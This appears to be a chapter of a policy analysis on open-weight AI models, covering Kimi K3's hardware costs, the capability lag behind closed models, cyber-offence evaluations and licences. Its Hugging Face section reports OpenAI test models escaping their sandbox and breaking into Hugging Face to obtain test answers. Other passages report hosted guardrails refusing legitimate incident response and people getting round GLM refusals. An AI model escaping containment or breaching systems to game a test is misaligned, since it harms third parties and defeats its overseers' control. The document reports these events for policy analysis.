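On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3. It published the weights at the end of the month under its own licence. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of coding web pages. In a broader ranking, it finished above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, while costing 40% less. Moonshot itself wrote in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

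The Commerce Department could not switch off a downloaded copy of K3 by sending a letter, but few people own a machine that could run one. K3 is therefore a hard test of the reach claim, that citizens can run a copy. It also offers some of the best evidence on the parity claim, that such a copy is good enough to matter.

### Why K3 needs so much memory

K3 uses a design called a mixture of experts. All but one of its 93 layers have 896 small networks, called "experts". For each token, a router picks 16 of them to run in each of these layers, along with two more experts that process every token. K3 therefore uses only 104 billion weights, about 3.7% of its total, to process any one token, and needs roughly as much computation per token as a model with 104 billion weights.

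The design does not save memory. The router selects experts separately for each token, and nobody can predict which ones the next token will need. Featherless, a company that sells access to K3, explains that all the experts therefore have to be in memory that the chips can read quickly. If some were on a disk, the model would stall whenever the router picked one of them.

K3 stores most of its weights as 4-bit numbers, and each block of 32 weights shares an extra 8 bits that set its scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. At that average, 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.5 terabytes. The published files are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, probably because some parts of the model use more precise numbers.

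Dell's download site carries *Kimi K3*, the technical summary that accompanies Moonshot AI's weights, and lists one compatible type of server. That server has eight Nvidia B300 chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, for a total of 2.3 terabytes. With the weights loaded, about three-quarters of a terabyte is left for the text the model is working on. A good home graphics card has 24 to 32 gigabytes, so it would take 49 of the larger cards just to hold the files. Volunteers have compressed K3 by storing its weights less precisely, but their smallest version is still 466 gigabytes. According to Featherless, compression that severe damages the model's coding ability so much that K3's published test scores are no longer meaningful.

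### What the options cost and who keeps control

Featherless published prices for most of the options in September 2026. It wants to persuade readers to pay a host, but its figures for chips are specific enough to check against other sellers. The estimate for a group comes from a user on Moonshot AI's page at Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open weights.

| Option | Approximate cost | Who could still watch the user or cut them off |
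|---|---|---|
| Buy two eight-chip servers for K3 | $740,000, plus power, cooling and staff | Nobody, unless the state seizes the servers |
| Share 16 linked desktop machines running K3 | Just over $100,000 | Whoever runs the machines for the group |
| Rent 16 chips for K3 | $69 an hour, or $50,000 a month | The cloud company, and any government with power over it |
| Pay a host for access to K3 | $50 of credit a month | The host, and any government with power over it |
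| Run a smaller open model at home | The price of the computer | Nobody |

A university, a city or a large newspaper could afford to buy the servers. The prices assume Nvidia's older H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. The buyer could run K3 without an internet connection, so no outsider would see what its staff asked. But a government can find servers more easily than it can find a file, because K3 needs racks of equipment and a large electricity supply, and the supplier knows where it delivered the servers.

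The group option is less certain. Users on the Hugging Face page disagree about the hardware. One says K3 needs at least 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Another replies that the first user wrongly assumed 8 bits per weight, and that 21 or 22 chips would probably be enough. The second user recommends 16 of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers, which would draw up to 2,500 watts, about as much as a large electric heater. This is an estimate, and nobody in the discussion reports having done it. If it does work, a cooperative of 1,000 people could own a copy of K3 for about $100 each. Members would have to share its time and trust the person who ran it, though they could replace that person.

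More people can afford to rent the hardware for K3 by the hour than by the month. In September the mid-market price was $4.29 an hour for each H200 chip, so an eight-hour session on 16 chips would cost about $550, which a small campaign group could afford occasionally. The renter chooses which version of the model to run and with what guardrails, and Moonshot cannot interfere. But the cloud company can close the renter's account, either by its own choice or because a government tells it to.

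Most people who use K3 will pay a host. Featherless says that it does not record its customers' requests, which is another example of what Brooks calls a parchment guarantee. But any company with the chips can offer K3, unlike Fable 5. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that three days after K3's launch, demand had overwhelmed Moonshot's compute and the company stopped accepting new subscriptions. Once the weights were public, people whom Moonshot had turned away could use K3 through other hosts without downloading anything, so open weights also give some protection to people who never run a model themselves. That protection fails if a government acts against every host within its reach.

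K3 could run from a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on AI chips but slower. The machine would have to read about 52 gigabytes of weights for every token. Featherless calculates that fast server memory, which delivers 576 gigabytes a second, would limit K3 to about 11 tokens a second, and to far fewer in practice. At the theoretical limit, K3 could generate about 300,000 tokens overnight. That is fast enough to summarise a stack of documents but too slow for an agent, an AI system that works through a long task by itself.

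Users may not need the largest open model. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released later that summer, is much smaller than K3, yet Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes it as matching the leading public American models and credits its developers' skill. Featherless quotes $7,592 a month for one customer's private copy of the earlier GLM-5.2 on four chips, less than a sixth of the cost of renting enough chips for K3. If that trend continues, the reach claim will be stronger for organisations with modest budgets. For now, a household would have to join a group to use K3 with full independence. On its own, it can either run a weaker model independently or use K3 through a host that could cut it off.

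### How many months behind

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's test score. Their answers differ because they choose different tests and define a match differently.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses this index to measure the lag on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch's researchers took the best open model and found the last date on which it could plausibly have equalled the best closed model. The average lag was four months. This was by a generous standard, under which they re-estimated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as equal if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these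 trials. When they required the open model to have a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had reported a lag of three months, but that was an average over almost three years. The lag had varied a good deal in that time, so the two figures do not show that open models had recently begun to fall behind. On a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, it shrank from 9.8 months in December 2024 to 3.4 months in June 2026, by the calculation of yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

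*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) also finds that open developers are catching up faster. It divides the history of language models into three eras and compares models on the benchmarks that mattered in each. With each new era, open developers took about half as long as in the previous era to match the closed model that started it. Most recently, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But a new era begins when a leading laboratory finds a new method, so the lag could widen again without warning.

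Other tests put open models further behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Part of the disagreement probably arises because some benchmarks' questions are public. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble them, which raises its score more than its usefulness. Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open models lagged by four to six months where the questions were public and by eight to ten months where they were private. Epoch AI says its own four-month figure may be too low for the same reason.

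To keep their questions secret, private testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where faults may lower the scores. But users' experience supports the private results. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their chosen benchmarks, yet they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

### The lag in hacking ability

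The lag matters most for security in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the source of the earlier estimate of four to seven months. AISI uses short tasks that each test one skill, and simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months before on the short tasks, and one from almost seven months before on the simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI trusts the simulated attacks less because it has fewer of them, and they contain no defenders who might respond.

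K3 was much further behind the frontier at hacking than its coding scores would suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models to step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker liked, while K3 did this with none.

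Later open models improved quickly. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier because it had this ability. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, and has long warned about open releases, but Epoch AI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model for hacking. By October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had placed it level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

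Moonshot then trained K3 further and released the result as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Franzen (2026) describes in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Its weights came out on 4 November, about five months after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that the lag between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same, while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

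| Measure | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, general ability of DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
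| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, hacking by Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI, models for home graphics cards | August 2025 | Up to 12 months |

The last row matters most to people who don't want to depend on anyone else. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. If that still held in late 2026, a home computer could run a model about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. Cloutier and colleagues write that most experts say the era of useful AI agents began with that model, because it was reliable. Epoch's finding is more than a year old, though, and public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models as much as those of large ones.

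### Models that only their developers can use

All of these measures count from the day a company releases a closed model, but the company has the model earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Fable 5 went on sale. Adding 114 days to a lag of four to seven months gives about eight to eleven months from when a laboratory has an ability to when the public can download a model that has it.

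That sum is rough because developers spend some of the time before release improving a model, so the version they have on the first day is not the one they sell. Open developers also hold models back. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of its team's work on making chips run faster, weeks or months before anyone else could try it. But that early access helped Moonshot, and the gap between a citizen and a powerful institution still runs from the day the institution got a model to the day the citizen could download an equal one.

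Government agencies and companies that don't develop AI can also have access to better models than citizens do. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, and federal agencies were among the first to get Mythos 5 back in June. Citizens are further behind these favoured agencies and companies than they are behind ordinary paying customers.

Guardrails also hide part of the difference. In Moonshot's comparison on one set of long programming tasks, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35. But on 35% of the tasks, Fable 5's guardrails had passed the work to a weaker model, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered Fable 5's score. The comparison is fair for customers, who get the same guardrails, but it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's own staff could do with the model.

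### What the lag means for a day's work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares their abilities by time horizon, a more practical measure than months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need for them. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours.

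Suppose open models follow the same curve some months later. The time horizon of the best open model is then 27 hours halved once for every 3.6 months of lag:

27 × 2^(−lag ÷ 3.6)

With a lag of four months, the owner of the best open model could hand over about 12.5 hours of work, or a day and a half's. With a lag of seven months, that falls to about 7 hours, or one working day. A customer of the best hosted model could hand over more than three days' work. The open model's figure falls to about 4 hours with the ten-month lag measured on private benchmarks, and to 2.7 hours with a year's lag, as for a model run on a home computer.

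These numbers are illustrative, since METR did not measure them. They depend on the assumptions that the doubling time was steady over the whole period, that a lag found on other tests applies to METR's tasks, and that the best public model is at 27 hours, the top of METR's range. They also exclude unreleased models.

The same lag in months is a bigger disadvantage when progress is faster. If time horizons doubled every seven months, a lag of four to seven months would leave open models at 18 to 13.5 hours, and faster doubling would lower those figures. Somebody whose task takes a skilled person five hours still loses little by using the open model, but somebody with a 27-hour task has to wait four to seven months for an open model that succeeds at it half the time.

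### Ten thousand copies of the same model

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or a century for a single agent running continuously.

A citizens' group that wanted to run K3 on this scale would need many sets of 16 chips. One set can serve several agents at once, because it can use each weight it reads from memory for more than one request. The number of agents it can serve depends on how much text each one has to keep in memory. If a set could serve 100 agents, the group would need 100 sets, which would cost about $600,000 for 88 hours at $69 per set per hour. If a set could serve only ten, the group would need 1,000 sets, at a cost of about $6 million.

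Prices for hosted models give a similar figure. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks, using 100 million tokens, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. If each of the 10,000 agents used that many tokens, the total would be $460,000 with the open model and about $850,000 with the closed one.

A national charity could raise half a million dollars for a single question it cared about enough, but a tenants' association could not. Even the charity would match only the number of agents. K3 trailed OpenAI's best public model in July, so 10,000 copies of it might well have found nothing. OpenAI could also afford to try again the following week if it failed. To have this capacity permanently, the charity would need to buy at least 100 sets of chips for about $74 million. Renting avoids that expense, but a cloud company would notice an order for 1,600 chips and could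 refuse it.

Repeated attempts can partly make up for a model's lower reliability. K3 completed AISI's simulated company attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. If each K3 attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. The best closed models would need two or three attempts to reach that level. Repetition works when success is easy to recognise and a failed attempt does little harm, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. In an attack on a real company, security staff might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest.

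Anyone can use this method, and the side with more chips can use it for longer, which weakens the parity claim. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a split that publishing weights does not change.

### When a weaker model is good enough

Advocates can answer that most people want to get something done without an institution's permission or knowledge, rather than to outdo it. A much weaker machine can be enough for that, as with the personal computer, provided the standard for success is fixed and no opponent is trying to raise it.

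For many protective uses, one copy of a model is enough and slow answers are tolerable. A patient can ask about a condition they would rather keep from their employer or insurer. A reporter can search leaked documents without sending them to a company that might have to hand them over. Residents can check whether the figures in a town council's budget add up. A model on a home computer can already do much of this work, so the citizens who need privacy most can often have it without K3 or 16 expensive chips.

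Keeping a service going is another such use. If a clinic has built its appointment system around a hosted model and loses access, it needs a replacement that can do the same job, which need not be the newest model. K3's largest effect is probably that it gives customers bargaining power, because they could switch to it. It costs 40% less than Opus 4.8 and several hosts compete to offer it, which limits what closed developers can charge even customers who never try K3.

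It is harder to judge whether K3 is good enough for legal work. On a legal research test reported by Moonshot, K3 scored 44.2, Opus 4.8 scored 43.8 and Fable 5 scored 49.5. K3 trails Fable 5 by about five points, but both fall more than fifty points short of a full score. For someone who only wants to know what the law says, the unreliability of all three models is a bigger problem than K3's lag, though the lag may matter in a court case.

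Institutions can also turn a task with a fixed standard into one where the standard rises as their own models improve. A weaker model can be enough to help someone fill in a benefits claim when an official reads the form. But if the agency uses a newer model to check every claim for inconsistencies, the claimant needs a model that can predict what the agency's model will flag. As institutions use more AI in their dealings with the public, a weaker model will be enough for fewer tasks.

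In bargaining, political persuasion and computer security, people already face opponents who adapt. Henry Papadatos, who opposes releasing models with dangerous abilities, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser. Working backwards from the fixes, the model built attacks on six versions of Firefox before users had received the updates, for only about $1,000 each.

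Even in security, defenders do not always need the best model. If criminals are using an open model, a defender can use the same one to look for the same flaws, and has the advantage of knowing its own systems. But a defender may be most of a year behind a state or laboratory that has an unreleased model. Whether an open model is good enough therefore depends on who the attacker is, and on whether the defender can start using the model before the attacker has finished.

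## How Hugging Face used an open model against an AI attack in July 2026

In July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that AI agents had broken into its systems. The hosted models it tried refused to help, so its staff investigated with GLM-5.2, an open model Z.ai had released a month earlier. Advocates soon cited the incident as proof that open weights help defenders more than attackers, which is one part of the balance claim.

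### The break-in and the refusals

The agents came from OpenAI, which was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) says it ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous work, so that it could measure their full capabilities. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test problems and broke in to get them. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never planned to release.

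According to Fortune (2026), the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July. The company's automated monitoring, which uses language models to separate real warnings from noise, detected the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials (the passwords and keys its services use). Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

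Hugging Face staff also had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. They first sent this material to leading hosted models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face wrote that these guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It did not name the providers, but Fortune later reported that the models were Anthropic's.

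Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. Agents built on the model went through the whole log, put the events in order, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

At that point nobody at Hugging Face knew whose models had attacked it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel stolen credentials that had turned up in OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

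### What the open model added

A request to explain malicious code looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a victim, so a hosted provider that blocks more attackers will usually block more defenders too. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so it could decide for itself which requests to allow. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a company under attack cannot have its tools refusing to examine the evidence or its account flagged for asking. He said open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission".

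This incident is better evidence for the withdrawal claim than the weakened answers and over-cautious coding filters of June, because here a refusal obstructed someone with an urgent and legitimate need. But it is still one company's account, Hugging Face gave no examples of the blocked requests, and its business depends on open models. Its conclusions are restrained, however. Hugging Face calls the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack.

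Running the model in-house also kept the log private. The log referred to stolen credentials, and sending it to a hosted provider would have given that information to another company. Hugging Face could easily have chosen OpenAI and sent the evidence to the company whose models had broken in. A promise of confidentiality would not have prevented this, because neither company yet knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

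A ban on Chinese models would have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2, Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. Hugging Face could have tried an American open model instead, but the US government's testers at CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model available when it came out.

CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. GLM-5.2 could still investigate an attack by an unreleased model that was well ahead of it. Reading the record of a break-in is easier than carrying one out, so a lag of some months did little harm here. This is encouraging for the parity claim, but only for work done after an intruder has got in.

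GLM-5.2 saved Hugging Face time, but it did not keep the intruder out, and staff could have replaced the credentials without it. Hugging Face was also lucky that the intruder did so little with the time it had. Fortune reports a later count of 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write the company's technical report, said the attacking agent "wasn't trying to break things". A criminal with the same abilities could have sold or deleted data over the weekend, before anyone read the log.

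Hugging Face also had its own chips and a security team. A commenter on the disclosure asked whether a smaller company without an expensive server could do something similar. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers, which would cost about $25,000 at the prices quoted for Kimi K3. A company also needs complete logs, software that lets a model search them, and somebody who can tell when the model is wrong, all of which may be harder to get than the hardware. Most small organisations would have to hire a security firm for this, so the open model would protect them through the firm.

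### Vetted access as an alternative

Hosted providers can also address the problem of refusals by checking who the defenders are and giving them a less restricted model. OpenAI does this through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and added Hugging Face to it after the attack. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) had already reported in June that OpenAI was making its specialised security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive. If Hugging Face had had access to that model when the attack happened, it might not have needed GLM-5.2.

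Vetted access to AI models has helped organisations find and fix many security flaws. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, grew to roughly 200 organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes for them, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

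For comparison, Z.ai counted more than 2,400 flaws that its GLM models had found by August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). These are the companies' own counts and may not measure the same thing. Still, the best evidence so far that AI can strengthen defences on a large scale comes from closed models available only to selected users, a point that advocates of open weights rarely mention.

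A weakness of vetted access is that the provider decides who qualifies, and defenders have to apply before an attack comes. Glasswing's members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, which were already among the best-defended organisations in the world. Z.ai argued, as Baptista and Chen report, that smaller security teams and open-source software developers should have such tools too. Vetted defenders can also lose access, as they did for two weeks in June when the Commerce Department's order took Claude Mythos 5 away from them. And they still have to send their logs to somebody else's machines.

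Z.ai tried combining the two approaches with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how the company let vetted security partners test the model for two weeks and then published the weights. By then, Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months. The lag between closed and open models had in effect given those partners a head start over any criminal waiting for a free download. A shorter lag would strengthen the parity claim but shrink that head start.

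### The dispute over who gains more

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026), Andrew Ng calls the incident a clear example of why open models make cyber-defence easier. He points out that a closed model launched the attack, the guardrails on another closed model hindered the defence, and an open model helped it. He would keep some guardrails, such as those against clearly criminal requests, but he compares a model to a hammer, which does good or harm depending mostly on who uses it.

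Ng is right about the defence, but the attack supports his case much less. OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for the test, so the incident showed what a very capable model can do without them. Anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its guardrails too, and OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable ability soon.

Delangue argues that attackers are already using AI agents, which "obviously don't respect any guardrails", so defenders need the same abilities. There is good evidence for the premise. In June, three weeks before Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round the model's refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards on its successor, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of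 the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

Delangue's argument is strong when criminals already have a model, because keeping it from defenders then achieves nothing. The argument does not settle whether a developer should release the next model, which criminals do not yet have. To justify that release, advocates need to show that it would help defenders more than attackers.

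Technology companies asserted in their July open letter that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Dario Amodei disputed this in a statement Anthropic published late that month, saying he thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more. He was most worried about biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, he wrote, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Amodei agreed with much of the letter, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied ever having wanted to ban open weights as a category. He wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

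Anthropic sells hosted models and benefits from doubts about open ones. Amodei gives a reason to think the answer could differ between fields, but no measurements. The letter's claim has the same weakness, since one successful investigation at Hugging Face does not show which side gains more overall.

### Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), published in October, reports the Epoch AI attacks on Firefox mentioned earlier. It tested a situation that should favour defenders, because they have already found a flaw and written the repair. Firefox is open source, so Mozilla's fixes become public before the updated browser reaches its 200 million users. Anyone who studies a fix can work out what was wrong with the old version, which most people are still using. Until recently, this took rare expertise and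 a lot of time.

The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to break into it. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. An attacker could have read files on the computer of anyone who visited the attacker's web page. No provider's safeguards intervened, although the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

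The price of about $1,000 for each version is somewhat misleading, because the team spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox experiments, including building a realistic test environment. A beginner could not have started with so little. But somebody has to pay that cost only once, and a criminal group could sell the result to others. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after the team spent about another $100,000, though a better open model or better instructions might have succeeded.

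The research also helped defenders by uncovering a second, previously unpublished flaw, which the attacks on the latest versions relied on. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

Closed models also create the danger. Anthropic's researchers had earlier given Mythos Preview 18 Firefox fixes, from which it built eight working attacks. It built eight more from 21 fixes to Windows, whose source code Microsoft keeps private. But Anthropic can cut off anyone who misuses that model, while Z.ai cannot cut off people who have downloaded GLM-5.3.

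### What decides the balance in a given field

Defenders do better where repairs reach people quickly. Firefox is close to the best case because it updates itself, but Anthropic found a median of 19 days between a fix and its release. Firefox and Chrome now publish updates every week, but a fix that appears just after one update can still wait seven days for the next, while GLM-5.3 needed two days at most. Mozilla could close this gap by keeping fixes secret until they are ready to ship, though this would make its development somewhat less open.

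Most devices are less well protected than browsers. SecureWorld expects the greatest harm to industrial equipment and cameras, which their owners rarely update. The developer jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that AI has made flaws quick to find and fix, and that the hard part is now getting the fixes installed. Giving defenders more AI can temporarily increase the danger, because attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix and exploit it until users install the fix.

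How much someone gains from an open model also depends on the skills they already had. Google gains little from GLM-5.3, since it already has experts and stronger models. A small charity and a small-time criminal both gain a lot, but the criminal can start at once and choose the target, while the charity has to prepare for an attack that may never come. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe says organised criminals could gain as well. He thinks no single task holds them back, but a private AI agent could help them with many tasks at once.

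By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to Interconnects. This is only partly reassuring, because victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face learned what had attacked it only because OpenAI worked it out and told the company.

Finally, victims can undo some of the damage. Hugging Face could replace its credentials and rebuild its machines, and a company with good backups can recover from an attack that wipes its files. But nobody can take back private records once a thief has copied them, so even in computing a fast repair does not always undo all the harm.

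On all these points biology looks worse for defenders. They cannot patch human bodies overnight as they can software, and a vaccine cannot help people who have already died. Public health agencies already employ people who understand viruses, so a model that shares this knowledge widely would add more to what attackers know than to what defenders know. The model could also help scientists design a vaccine, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. The best reply to Amodei is that attackers face physical obstacles too, because growing and handling a virus takes laboratory skills that instructions may not teach. The main uncertainty is how far a model can make up for a lack of those skills, and this may change from one model to the next.

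Amodei wants to settle such questions with tests before release. These tests can measure how much a model would help an attacker, but not how fast factories install updates or whether a small charity has anyone to read its logs. Defenders can improve both, as Buterin recommends, without anyone restricting a model. For example, if browser makers delivered each fix within hours of publishing it, attackers would have much less time to use GLM-5.3 to turn that fix into an attack.

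## Llama, Kimi, OLMo and Apertus: how much openness independence needs

Hugging Face needed only GLM-5.2's weights from Z.ai to investigate its intruder. Somebody trying to trace the source of GLM-5.2's answers about Taiwan would also want the training data, which Z.ai keeps private. Somebody who had to build a successor if Z.ai stopped releasing models might want it too. The extent to which a downloaded copy is free of outside control therefore depends partly on what the developer publishes besides the weights.

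### What four developers publish

Llama 4 is the newest generation of Meta's Llama models. The *Llama 4* entry in the European Open Source AI Index, a public database that tracks how open AI models are, reports that people must give Meta a lot of personal information to get the weights, and that the published code only runs the model. Meta says it trained Llama 4 on public and licensed material, public Facebook and Instagram posts, and people's conversations with its AI assistant. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta a point for naming these kinds of source, but outsiders cannot check whether a particular book or post was in the training data.

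Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 and a technical report. Two days before the weights came out, Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, expected the training data and training pipeline to stay closed. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* had found no code or base weights in the repository of an earlier Kimi model. Base weights are the model after the main stage of training, before the developer teaches it how to answer and what to refuse. Without base weights, people who disagree with that later training have to undo it.

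OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, and Apertus from Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre. Both are fully open models under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell copies. With OLMo 3, the Allen Institute published its training data, its software, and the examples it used to teach the model to follow instructions. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave the OLMo family 89 points on its openness index, the highest score at the index's launch.

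| Release | Weights | Licence | Training code | Training data | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Yes, after registration | Restrictive | No | No | Partial |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Yes | Free, except for some large businesses | No | No | Partial |
| OLMo 3 (November 2025) | Yes | Free | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apertus (September 2025) | Yes | Free | Yes | Yes | Yes |

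The two fully open models are also much easier to run. The largest OLMo 3 has 32 billion weights and the largest Apertus has 70 billion. If these were stored as compactly as K3's weights, they would take up about 17 and 37 gigabytes, so OLMo 3 would fit on one good home graphics card and Apertus on two. But neither was close to the frontier even when it came out.

### What the licences allow

A licence cannot physically stop someone from running a model they have downloaded, but it matters to anyone with something to lose in court. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets Meta end the licence if a user breaks any of its terms, and the user must then delete the model. Those terms include a use policy, which the agreement links to without saying whether later changes bind people who already have the model. The licence also ends automatically if the user files a lawsuit claiming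 that Llama 4 or its output infringes their intellectual property. A newspaper that relied on Llama 4 would lose its licence the day it sued Meta over the model reproducing its articles.

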